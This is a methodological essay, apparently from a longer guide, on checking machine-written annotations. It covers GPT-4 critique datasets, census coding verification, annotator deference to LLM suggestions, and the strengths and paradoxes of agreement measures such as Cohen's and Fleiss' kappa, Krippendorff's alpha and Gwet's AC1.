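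The smaller models' results are a further reason for caution, because they show that a model can match people's categories and still write worse critiques. Both smaller models' categories overlapped with the workers' in 84% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-4's did, but workers liked their critiques less. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on human-annotated data may have helped the smaller models choose categories.

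### Scores within one point

GPT-4's score for the explanation was within one point of the workers' score in 88% of cases. The scale has six values, from 0 to 5, so two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

A simple rule that scored an explanation 5 if the student's answer was right and 2 if it was wrong would probably do much better than random choice. Gu and colleagues report average explanation scores among the training critiques that workers rated as good, separately for each student model and for science and common sense. These averages ranged from 3.95 to 4.99 for right answers and from 1.55 to 2.36 for wrong ones. The rule would often come within a point of the workers' scores without using the text of the explanations. GPT-4 had the correct answer in its prompt, and most workers could presumably answer grade-school questions, so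 some of the 88% may reflect agreement about the answer rather than about the explanation.

The scores also did not distinguish the three models. The two smaller models' scores were within one point of the workers' scores in 87% and 88% of cases, almost exactly as often as GPT-4's.

### The parts without a question of their own

According to the Allen Institute's list of data fields, the files contain each worker's flaw categories, score for the explanation, and rating of each critique.

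| Part of the critique | What the worker was asked |
|---|---|
| Flaw category | To choose categories before seeing the critique |
| Score | To score the explanation before seeing the critique |
| Main flaw | Nothing separate |
| General suggestion | Nothing separate |
| Specific suggestion | Nothing separate |
| All five parts together | To rate the critique from 0 to 3 |

The three parts that GPT-4 wrote in its own words had no questions of their own, though they contain most of what someone would want from a critique. Workers judged them only through the overall rating, so a 2 for the lawnmower critique could mean that the main flaw was wrong but the advice was good, that the advice was wordy, or that the category was slightly off.

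A matching score also can't replace a check of the critique's text. One question asks why a bear cub learns to stay away from unknown bears. GPT-3.5 correctly explained that the mother teaches the cub to do so, but then chose the answer that unknown bears look harmless. The larger of the two smaller models pointed out that the answer contradicted the explanation. The other wrote that looking harmless was the correct answer, and Gu and colleagues list its critique as invalid. Both models gave the explanation a score of 2.

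Gu and colleagues conclude that researchers could analyse GPT-4's raw critiques and expect much the same results as from human-verified ones. That seems reasonable for comparing how well different models explain themselves, where mistakes in individual critiques matter less. Relying on raw critiques is less safe for the other uses they propose, such as collecting the general suggestions to improve a model, because a false suggestion could be copied many times. A separate yes-or-no question about each suggestion would have provided better evidence.

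### Workers who wrote the critiques themselves

A year earlier, Mechanical Turk workers had produced similar parts from scratch. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) showed workers a news article with a one-sentence summary by the program PEGASUS. The workers looked for factual errors in the summary, and their answers became the DeFacto dataset.

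Each worker decided whether the summary had an error and, if so, whether it was extrinsic (information that is not in the article) or intrinsic (a misreading of the article). The worker then explained the decision, selected a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for fixing the summary, and corrected it. In one example, the summary said a scene with iguanas and snakes was in the series *Planet Earth II*, but the article did not mention the series. The worker explained this, wrote an instruction to remove the series name, and removed it.

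This took much more effort than rating a critique. Workers first had to pass a test of three real tasks, which the researchers marked by hand, and relatively few did. Workers earned $1.20 to $2.00 per assignment at a rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes each. Liu and colleagues collected 2,561 examples and attributed the dataset's small size to limited time and money.

Most examples had one annotator, but 100 had three, which let the researchers measure agreement. They used Krippendorff's alpha for the decisions about errors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the written parts, they measured shared words on a scale from 0 to 100.

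| What workers decided or wrote | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|
| Whether the summary had an extrinsic error | Alpha of 0.56 |
| Whether it had an intrinsic error | Alpha of 0.19 |
| Whether it had any factual error | Alpha of 0.53 |
| Sentence chosen as evidence | Same sentence 44% of the time |
| Explanation | Word overlap of 31 |
| Instruction | Word overlap of 51 |
| Corrected summary | Word overlap of 72 |

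These workers had passed a stricter screening than a minimum approval rate, but they still agreed only moderately on whether a summary contained an error, and they barely agreed on intrinsic errors. The measure that produced 91.9% for GPT-4's critiques would have been 100% for every row about errors despite this disagreement, because when three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two must give the same answer.

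The comparison shows that even screened workers can disagree when finding and classifying errors in machine-written text. It does not show that the workers who judged GPT-4's critiques agreed less than they seemed to, because the tasks were different and nobody has published a comparable alpha for their flaw categories.

The word overlaps are harder to interpret, since two people can make the same point in different words. The corrected summaries look most alike, but the workers all started from the same sentence and had to change as little as possible. On average, a corrected summary had a word overlap of 76 with the original, slightly more than two workers' corrections had with each other.

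Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write the instructions and had three Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 100 examples. Workers considered 24% of the model's instructions fully equivalent to the ones a person had written and 45% partly equivalent. Asked whether the instruction was useful for correcting the error, they answered yes for 39% and partly for 31%. Liu and colleagues suggest that more instructions were useful than equivalent because an error can have several good corrections, such as deleting a wrong name or replacing it with the right one.

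The model was much weaker than GPT-4, so the low figures do not mean these workers were stricter. But the usefulness question directly checked a machine-written suggestion, and workers were willing to answer no.

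## Judging before or after seeing the machine's answer

The workers who judged GPT-4's critiques chose a flaw category and a score before seeing the critique, then rated the critique with its text in view. Survey statisticians named both orders long before language models existed. In dependent verification, the checker sees the proposed answer before forming a judgment. In independent verification, the checker judges the item without seeing the proposed answer, and the requester then compares the two answers.

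The terms come from work on censuses and other large surveys. People describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks called coders assign each description a numeric code from an official list of occupations or industries. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that coding took more than 300 person-years for Sweden's 1970 census, and that error rates of 10% to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Statistical offices therefore had other clerks check the codes, and some offices measured how well the checking worked.

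### The steps of each form

As Lyberg defines it, dependent verification has three steps:

1. Coder A gives the description a code number.
2. Verifier B looks at the description and at A's number, and decides whether the number is correct.
3. If B thinks it is correct, it stays. Otherwise B changes it.

Independent verification replaces the second and third steps:

1. Coder A gives the description a code number.
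2. One or more other coders also code the description, without knowing what anyone else chose.
3. The office matches the numbers, and a rule fixed in advance determines the final one.

When a program produces the labels, it takes the place of coder A. In the independent form, the worker doesn't need to know that a program has already labelled the item.

To keep a second coder from seeing the first coder's numbers, offices used to have to cover them up, copy the census forms, or have each coder write on a separate sheet. On a crowdsourcing site, the requester only has to leave the label off the screen.

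A requester can also combine the forms by asking for a judgment first, then showing the machine's label and letting the worker revise. The requester should store both answers, because only the first is independent of the machine's label.

### The errors that checkers let through

Until 1967, Statistics Sweden more or less took dependent verification for granted. That year it tested the method on forms from the 1965 census that verifiers had already checked. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of the forms, and the majority answer served as the correct one. Lyberg could then count the errors before and after the original check.

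The first coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases on an easy item, each person's relationship to the head of the household. Verification reduced these to 9, a drop of 53%. For industry, which had a three-digit code, it reduced errors from 80 to 53 in 548 cases, a drop of only 34%. Verification cost more than a fifth as much as the original coding.

The majority of three skilled coders can also be wrong, and Lyberg thinks the method probably made dependent verification look worse than it was. This is a much bigger concern for industry, where all three agreed in only 86% of cases, than for the household item, where they disagreed on 5 of 1,152. The check still missed about half of the errors on the household item, although 19 errors is a small sample.

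Statistics Sweden came to assume, as a rule of thumb, that dependent verifiers miss 50% of errors. American results were similar or worse. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris's account of methods at the US National Center for Health Statistics, cites studies there and at the Census Bureau in which verifiers accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw but almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. For machine annotations, these two kinds of error are called false acceptance and false rejection. Harris adds that dependent verification worked better for simple facts such as age and place of birth than for medical codes, which require judgment.

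Later experiments had similar results. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), coders missed at least half of the errors. The paper also covers listers, who update the lists of homes that survey organisations use to draw samples. They did better than the coders, adding 81% of the homes missing from the list they received, perhaps because a missing house is easy to see from the street. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reports that listers who started from an existing list tended to leave missing homes off and keep ones that did not belong.

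In all these studies, people checked lists or codes that other people had probably made. Workers may trust a program more or less than they trust a colleague, so we can't assume the 50% rule holds for machine annotations. But it shows that trained, paid clerks miss many errors when they can see the proposed answer.

If checkers miss a fixed share of errors, the final quality depends heavily on the first pass. Lyberg gives the example of an office with two groups of coders, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 20%. Offices usually let the weaker group code and the better group verify. If verifiers in either group catch half of the errors, this arrangement leaves an error rate of 10%, while swapping the groups leaves 5%. Managers resisted the swap. The same reasoning applies to machine labels, so a requester who depends on this kind of check may gain more from a better program than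 from better checkers.

Missed errors also distort decisions about whole batches. Harris considers an office that checks a sample of 90 codes and accepts the batch if it finds no more than seven errors. If 14% of the codes in the batch are wrong, the office would accept it about 5% of the time with a checker who catches every error, but 71% of the time with one who misses half. A researcher who checks a sample of a model's labels before using the rest faces the same problem.

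### Four reasons to go along with a suggestion

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, restate four principles with which Lyberg and colleagues had explained these failures in 2012, and apply them to people who review a machine's suggestions:

1. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it thoroughly.
2. They use rules of thumb instead of assessing each case. If the first few suggestions look good, they may assume the rest are good too.
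3. Liking, familiarity or trust in the source can override reasoning.
4. They expect a system to follow some logic, so they may give a wrong suggestion the benefit of the doubt.

The four reasons workers go along with a machine's label call for different remedies. If workers accept labels because rejecting them takes more effort, the requester can make rejecting as easy as accepting, but this will do little if they accept labels because they trust the machine. Hiding the label until the worker has answered deals with all four reasons, because the worker has no suggestion to follow.

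The principles are plausible, but the old detection rates do not show which of them applied. Beck and colleagues drew testable predictions from the first three but not the fourth, because they could not observe whether people assumed a pattern. Their experiment showed everyone suggestions, so it does not compare dependent with independent verification.

### What the independent form costs

Independent verification requires at least one full labelling of every item, plus a rule for mismatches. The simplest rule is a majority vote. For the 1960 US census, three coders coded each verified item, and two matching answers decided the code. If all three differed, the office took special measures. The first two answers often matched, which made the third unnecessary. In 1970, the US and Swedish censuses started with two coders and called in a third only when they disagreed.

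The same procedure works with a program as the first coder. Suppose a program and the workers who check it are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no label, and their mistakes are independent. On 1,000 items, the first worker's answer matches the program's in 820 cases, and both are wrong in 10 of these. A second worker settles the remaining 180 and gets 18 wrong. The requester pays for 1,180 labels, and 28 errors remain. If dependent checkers caught half of the program's 100 errors and changed no correct labels, 50 errors would remain after 1,000 checks. Whether removing another 22 errors is worth the extra cost depends on how much longer a label takes than a check.

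Real mistakes are not fully independent, because some items are hard for everyone. Harris describes a study of medical coding for deaths in which three coders chose the same code 90.3% of the time. Unanimous codes were correct 98.5% of the time, but codes chosen by only two of the three were correct slightly less than 80% of the time. Overall, majority codes were correct about 97% of the time. In 1982 the Center moved to two coders, with a third to settle disagreements. This change and smaller samples together cut the yearly cost of checking three coding operations by 75%.

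Two careless coders can also outvote a careful one. In an example Lyberg takes from Harris, the instructions give code 111 for a certain diagnosis but change it to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Coders who stop reading too early agree on 111, and the coder who read on is marked wrong. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders hurt good ones in this way and found that they did not, though Lyberg believes it must happen now and then. A program and a hurried worker could likewise make the same mistake, for example by taking any "president" in a business story for the head of a company.

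A mismatch also doesn't show that the program was wrong. Lyberg notes that a coder who codes the same material twice, some weeks apart, may give different answers for more than 10% of it. If workers are that inconsistent, many of the mismatches a requester pays to resolve will come from workers' mistakes.

Finally, a worker's independent answer has to be comparable with the machine's. Matching is easy when everyone chooses from a fixed list, but two people who find the same flaw in an explanation will describe it in different words. For a written critique, a requester can compare the category and score directly, but would need another person to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

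### GPT-4's suggestions for conversation themes

The census studies did not settle whether people would defer to a language model in the same way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with workers from Prolific. The figures below come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The abstract of the version published in July 2025 gives 350 annotators.

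The annotators read quotes from recorded group conversations and marked the themes each quote touched on. The main dataset had 200 quotes from conversations held in New York in 2022 about community resources and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for it under seven headings. One label was "Getting back to normal", as a reason for getting vaccinated. A second set of 200 quotes came from conversations in Boston before the city's 2021 mayoral election, with 41 labels under nine headings.

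Five annotators labelled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody took part in more than one version. For the New York quotes, there were four main versions:

- Annotators saw no suggestions.
- A list of GPT-4's labels appeared below the quote as "Suggested tags".
- The same list appeared as "Suggested tags from AI".
- GPT-4's labels appeared already highlighted among the answer options.

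In another version, the suggestions came from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The group without suggestions did independent verification, since Schroeder and colleagues could compare its labels with each model's afterwards. The other groups did dependent verification, although they still had to answer a question under each heading instead of saying yes or no to GPT-4's list.

Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would speed up the work, but annotators were no faster with them. The next table gives the average time per New York quote and the share of the model's labels that at least three, at least four or all five annotators also chose.

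| What annotators saw | Seconds per quote | Chosen by at least three | By at least four | By all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | 54 | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's suggestions, in the three formats | 66 to 79 | 81% to 87% | 56% to 65% | 28% to 38% |
| Llama's suggestions, as a list | 91 | 65% | 53% | 30% |

Annotators took 66 seconds per quote with highlighted labels, and 78 and 79 with the two kinds of list. On the Boston quotes, times rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 with GPT-4's list. Annotators who saw suggestions had to answer an extra question about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. That may explain the 12 extra seconds for highlighted labels, but it seems less likely to explain all of the 37 extra seconds for Llama's list. Annotators probably also spent time reading the suggestions and weighing them against their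 own views.

Suggestions had a much larger effect on the answers. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing them, and more than 80% when they could see them. The quotes and GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so a requester who counted confirmed labels would have reported twice the acceptance rate by showing annotators the suggestions.

Annotators unanimously agreed with GPT-4 most often when its labels were highlighted, at 38%. Neither the way the suggestions appeared nor the mention of AI notably changed how helpful annotators found them. The average rating was 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2.

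Annotators who saw suggestions for the New York quotes also reported more confidence in their understanding of the task and the community, with small to medium differences. Across all versions, annotators failed 11.6% of the test questions, with no significant difference between those who had help and those who did not. This is only weak evidence that annotators kept thinking for themselves, because Schroeder and colleagues had chosen test questions on which nearly everyone in a trial run agreed, and deference to a model would do most harm on doubtful cases.

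Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since it's easy to overlook a theme when there are 20 to consider, and a suggestion can remind an annotator of one that fits. The study had no expert answers to distinguish useful reminders from undue influence. But the highlighted labels were the same ones that appeared in the lists, so the higher rate of unanimous agreement suggests that the presentation itself influenced annotators.

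The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without them, the majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. When workers could see GPT-4's list, the majority applied it to 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common. A health department that read the second set of results might well put more effort into publishing statistics.

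### The model's score against labels it helped to make

Researchers often measure a model's performance against human labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 twice on the New York quotes, first against the labels of annotators who had worked alone and then against those of annotators who had seen its list. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds labels the annotators did not choose or misses labels they chose.

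| Label | GPT-4's score against unassisted labels | Against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, and only the reference changed. Llama's average also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the reference came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. The scores rose most where GPT-4 and the unassisted annotators had disagreed most. The score in the last row did not change because GPT-4 and the annotators already largely agreed about that label.

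A majority vote among five people did not prevent this. Five people who have all read the same suggestion, unlike the workers in Snow and colleagues' experiments, may make the same mistake for the same reason, and the vote does not correct it.

These results come from crowd workers on a task with few clear right answers. Experts might defer less, and so might workers on a task where wrong labels are obvious. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives or the model's confidence, instead of a single set of labels, could also weaken the effect.

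### When a visible label saves time

A small study gives some support to the dependent form. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as joy, irony and trustworthiness. Two annotators then checked 40 short texts with the model's labels in view and corrected any they disagreed with. They agreed with each other, and with the model, between 70% and 80% of the time.

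Langner and colleagues then hid the model's labels and had the annotators work from scratch. Agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer. They decided to keep showing the labels, and the annotators checked another 160 texts that way.

That was a reasonable choice for a project with little money, but the evidence behind it is thin. Langner and colleagues used only two annotators and do not report how far agreement fell. The annotators had seen the model's labels for 40 texts before they worked without them, so they may have picked up its labelling patterns. The comparison measured agreement, not accuracy, so it does not show how many of the model's mistakes the annotators caught in either condition.

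The two studies had different results for annotation time, possibly because their tasks were designed differently. In Langner and colleagues' study, the labels were already filled in, and an annotator who agreed with one could leave it alone. Annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had to go through every heading whether or not they saw suggestions, so the suggestions added to their reading. Among the versions with GPT-4's help, the one with the labels already highlighted was the quickest and produced the most unanimous agreement with GPT-4. Showing labels already in place makes checking quick, but it also makes it easy to approve a label without thinking about it.

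Dependent verification is cheaper only if checking the items and correcting the rejected ones takes less time than labelling them all. A requester can find this out in advance by timing a few dozen items in both forms. The saving is large for boxes around objects, as in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study. There was no saving for the New York quotes, so the independent form would have cost no more per answer and avoided the influence of the suggestions.

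### Sending people only the doubtful labels

Requesters can also reduce the cost by having people look at fewer items. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) propose a method in which a language model labels each item and explains its choice. A second model, trained for the purpose, scores each label and explanation, and people relabel only the items with the lowest scores.

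Wang and colleagues report that the second model could identify labels that were likely to be wrong. How much the method saves depends on how well the model does this. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 labels with the lowest scores. If people relabel these 200 perfectly, 40 errors remain. Dependent checkers who looked at all 1,000 labels and caught half of the errors would leave 50. Relabeling requires 200 full labels, while checking requires 1,000 checks, so relabeling is cheaper if a label takes less than five times as long as a check.

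Selection also makes it easier to notice people who approve every label. In this example, they would be wrong about 30% of the selected labels, compared with 10% of the full set.

People can still do the last step either before or after seeing the machine's answer. Megagon Labs, the research lab behind the method, writes that the model's explanations can help annotators understand and trust it. Trust is useful when the label is right, but the labels that reach this step are the most likely to be wrong, and a fluent explanation could persuade an annotator to keep a wrong one. Wang and colleagues ran crowdsourced studies of how seeing the labels and explanations affected people's answers. A cautious requester could hide both until the annotator has answered. This would add little cost because only a fraction of the items reach this step.

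No one checked the other 40 errors in the example because their scores were too high. This is likely to happen when both models rate the same wrong answer highly. To estimate how many such errors there are, the requester can have people label a random sample of the items with high-scoring labels without seeing the model's answers.

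## Agreement coefficients when most answers are yes

Researchers often have several people check the same machine annotations and report how much they agree. Liu and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.53 for factual errors in summaries, while Gu and colleagues reported how often at least two of three workers chose the same category. These figures come from different formulas, some of which give surprising results when most answers are yes, as is usual when people check a good program's output.

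### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters check 4,000 machine annotations, of which 3,600 are right. Each rater accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. On average, their answers would look like this:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A accepts** | 3,253 | 207 | 3,460 |
| **Rater A rejects** | 207 | 333 | 540 |
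| **Total** | 3,460 | 540 | 4,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of annotations that get the same answer from both raters, here (3,253 + 333) / 4,000, or 0.90. It is easy to understand, but Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue against comparing it across studies because raters agree more often by chance when they have fewer answers to choose from, and when one answer is much more common than the rest. If 95% of the sentences in a collection are statements and 5% are requests, two people who label them at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

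Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater had kept the same acceptance rate but answered without regard to the item:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each rater in the example accepts 86.5% of the annotations. By chance, both would accept 74.8% of them (0.865 × 0.865) and both would reject 1.8% (0.135 × 0.135), so the expected agreement is 76.6%. The observed agreement is 89.7%, so kappa is (0.897 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or 0.56. The two raters achieved just over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

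If both raters accept every annotation, the expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Kappa is also a poor way to compare workers with the program. If people check only items to which the program answered yes, the program's answer never varies, and kappa between program and person is exactly 0 however accurate both are. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, for example, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had language models decide which research papers were about generating text, then had people label 110 papers that a majority of the models had marked yes. The people agreed for 74.5% of them. That figure is an acceptance rate, and correcting it for chance would not make it more informative. The coefficients are useful for comparing people with one another.

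### Raters who differ in strictness

Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every item. On Mechanical Turk, different workers usually answered different HITs, so researchers often used Fleiss' kappa, a version that Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It scores each item by the fraction of worker pairs that agree. If three workers answer yes, yes and no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. In general, if *r* workers judge an item and *n* of them choose a given answer, the item's score is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all answers, divided by *r*(*r* − 1). The observed agreement is the average score over all items.

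Fleiss calculated expected agreement by pooling everyone's answers. If 80% of all answers are yes, two answers drawn at random match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. The calculation does not use the workers' identities, but every item must have the same number of answers.

The choice between individual and pooled acceptance rates matters when one rater is more lenient than another. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 90 of 100 annotations and a strict one accepts 60, all of which the lenient rater also accepts. Raw agreement is 0.70. Cohen's kappa, which uses individual rates, is 0.29, while Fleiss' method, which pools them, gives 0.20. If each rater accepts 75 annotations and they still disagree on 30, both methods give 0.20. With the same raw agreement, Cohen's kappa is therefore higher when the raters differ more in strictness. *High agreement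 but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this as one of two paradoxes of kappa.

Artstein and Poesio argue that both versions are valid because they measure different things. Cohen's kappa measures how far two particular people agree beyond what their own habits would produce. For example, if an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", an investor can trust the advice more than if two optimists had said it. Pooled coefficients measure whether other raters from the same pool would give the same answers. This usually matters more to a requester who has several workers check a sample and then pays one worker to check each remaining item. Artstein and Poesio add that the two versions seldom differ much in practice and that the difference shrinks as the number of raters grows.

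### Missing answers, ordered scales and several labels

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two answers to the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole study. For yes-or-no answers, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. Alpha then differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, writes that alpha equals Cohen's kappa when two people label every item. Artstein and Poesio's derivation contradicts this, as does the example of the lenient and strict raters, where alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.29.

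Alpha allows items to have different numbers of answers, so it can still be calculated when a few are missing. It also lets the researcher choose a distance that suits the scale. Gu and colleagues' workers rated each critique from 0 to 3, and someone who gives a 2 disagrees only slightly with someone who gives a 3. With squared differences, the distance between those two ratings would be 1, while the distance between a 0 and a 3 would be 9. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa also accounts for the size of disagreements, but only between two raters. Different distances produce different alphas from the same answers, so an alpha for an ordered scale means little unless the researcher states which distance was used.

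In their usual forms, these measures assume one answer per item. If workers can tick several labels, a simple option is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) do this with a generalised Fleiss' kappa in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*. They calculate the observed and expected agreement for each label, then divide the sum of (observed − expected) by the sum of (1 − expected). Their measure can handle missing answers, varying numbers of raters, and labels that become available only after a worker has chosen another.

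The method would suit a worker who confirms the location, category and explanation of an error separately, but, oddly, it gives no credit for labels that everyone always chooses. In one of Moons and Vandervieren's examples, four raters judge ten items. All four choose the first two labels for every item, and they split evenly on the third. The coefficient is −0.33, the lowest possible value, because the first two labels add nothing to either sum. Moons and Vandervieren offer a correction that gives full credit for such labels and raises the coefficient to 0.73. In verification, this correction could be a mistake, since workers may not be checking a part of the annotation that they all always confirm.

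An older method, proportional overlap, divides the number of labels two raters share by the number chosen by at least one of them. If one worker marks a critique's flaws as "incorrect information" and "incomplete reasoning" and another marks only "incorrect information", their agreement is 1/2. Gu and colleagues' measure would have counted that as full agreement.

### The prevalence problem

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox, which matters more for verification, is that raters can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa if one answer is much more common than the other. The next table shows how agreement between the two careful raters changes as the program improves, if they still accept 95% of right annotations and 10% of wrong ones.

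| Annotations that are right | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The raters are equally good in every row. A requester who switched to a better program but kept the same workers would see kappa fall, and might wrongly conclude that the workers had become careless. For the same reason, a paper that reports a higher kappa than another did not necessarily have better raters.

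Artstein and Poesio nevertheless defend the low values. They show algebraically that when two raters have the same acceptance rate, kappa is the probability that one rater rejects an annotation the other rejected, minus the probability that the same rater rejects one the other accepted. When 90% of the annotations are right, these probabilities are 62% and 6%, which gives a kappa of 0.56. When 98% are right, they are 28% and 5%, which gives 0.23.

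The first probability falls because most rejections become mistakes. With 98% of 4,000 annotations right, each rater correctly rejects 72 of the 80 wrong ones but also rejects 196 right ones. Since the raters make these mistakes independently, they mostly reject different annotations. The low kappa correctly indicates that a requester who discarded everything one rater rejected would lose far more right annotations than wrong ones. Artstein and Poesio consider agreement on the rare answer to be the real test, because two people can agree on the common answer without distinguishing between the items.

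Kappa is thus a reasonable measure of how well a set of answers separates good annotations from bad, but it is misleading about the raters' skill. To measure skill, a requester needs the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

### Gwet's AC1 and the raters who never look

Kilem Gwet regards the low values as a fault in kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, only the first rater finds it in five, only the second finds it in two, and they never agree that it is absent. Raw agreement is 0.94, but Cohen's kappa is −0.02, which implies that the raters agreed less often than they would by chance, a conclusion Gwet considers absurd.

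Gwet's objection is that kappa calculates chance agreement as if every answer might be a guess, when raters probably guess only on the items they find hard. In the model behind AC1, a rater either knows the right answer or guesses, and a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. Lots of guessing would push the answers towards an even split, so a very uneven split suggests that there was little guessing. If *p* is the share of all answers that are yes, the expected agreement is:

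expected agreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

AC1 then has the same form as kappa. With more than two possible answers, the expected agreement is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the answers, divided by the number of answers minus one. AC1 works for any number of raters, and a version called AC2 handles ordered scales. For Gwet's 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

Gwet also tested AC1 in simulations where 95% of people had the trait. When both raters guessed on 5% of cases, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability as Gwet defines it, while AC1 was less than 1% below. When one rater guessed on 20% of cases, kappa was almost 60% too low and AC1 was about 1% to 2% too low. Others have recommended AC1 on similar grounds. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) did so in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, where they compared it with kappa on three people's quality ratings of 57 clinical trials.

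AC1 seems at first to solve the problem for verification too. For the two careful raters, it rises from 0.73 when half of the annotations are right to 0.86 when 90% are right and 0.89 when 98% are right. Two other raters, however, might accept 99% of the annotations without looking and reject the remaining 1% at random.

| | Two careful raters, 90% of annotations right | Two raters who do not look |
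|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

AC1 is higher for the raters who click yes without reading than for the careful ones, because it assumes that people who do not know the answer say no half the time. Since the careless raters' answers are almost all yes, the formula gives an estimate that one or both of them guessed on only 4% of the annotations, compared with 47% for the careful raters. Gwet's simulations could not have revealed this weakness, because the simulated raters guessed in the way the formula assumes.

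If the 125 people in Gwet's example were machine annotations, the two raters would have rejected seven between them, but never the same one. Two attentive people might produce those answers, but so might two inattentive people who occasionally press the wrong key. The answers alone are not enough to tell which happened, and a coefficient of 0.94 makes that uncertainty easy to miss.

Moons and Vandervieren present both Gwet's objection and a reply from Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who consider it well known that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. For verification, Kraemer and colleagues seem to have the better case. AC1 is defensible if a researcher has separate evidence that the raters read the annotations, such as a good score on seeded errors. AC1 cannot supply that evidence itself, and choosing it only because kappa was low hides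 the problem that lowered kappa.

### Choosing a coefficient and reading its value

| Measure | Question it answers | Raters | Missing answers | Ordered scale | Several labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do two answers match? | Two, or the average over pairs | No | No | One label at a time |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do these two people agree beyond their own habits? | Two | No | Weighted version | Average or pool over labels |
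| Fleiss' kappa | How far would raters from this pool agree beyond chance? | Three or more | No | No | Moons and Vandervieren's version |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, counting how far apart the answers are | Two or more | Yes | Yes | With a distance between sets of labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | How far do raters agree if guesses split evenly? | Two or more | Yes | AC2 | One label at a time |

The entries on raters, missing answers and scales mostly follow James, who also rates sensitivity to an uneven split as high for both kappas, moderate for alpha and low for AC1. For yes-or-no answers, though, alpha offers no real protection against an uneven split. In the example with 90% of annotations right, it is 0.56, the same as Cohen's kappa. James considers raw agreement useful as a simple baseline, particularly in crowdsourced studies, but recommends reporting a chance-corrected measure with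 it.

Researchers often describe agreement values in words. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Researchers working with language data have mostly followed Krippendorff's stricter convention, in which a value above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". The problem is worse in verification, because the kappa for two equally careful raters can fall in different categories depending on how accurate the program is.

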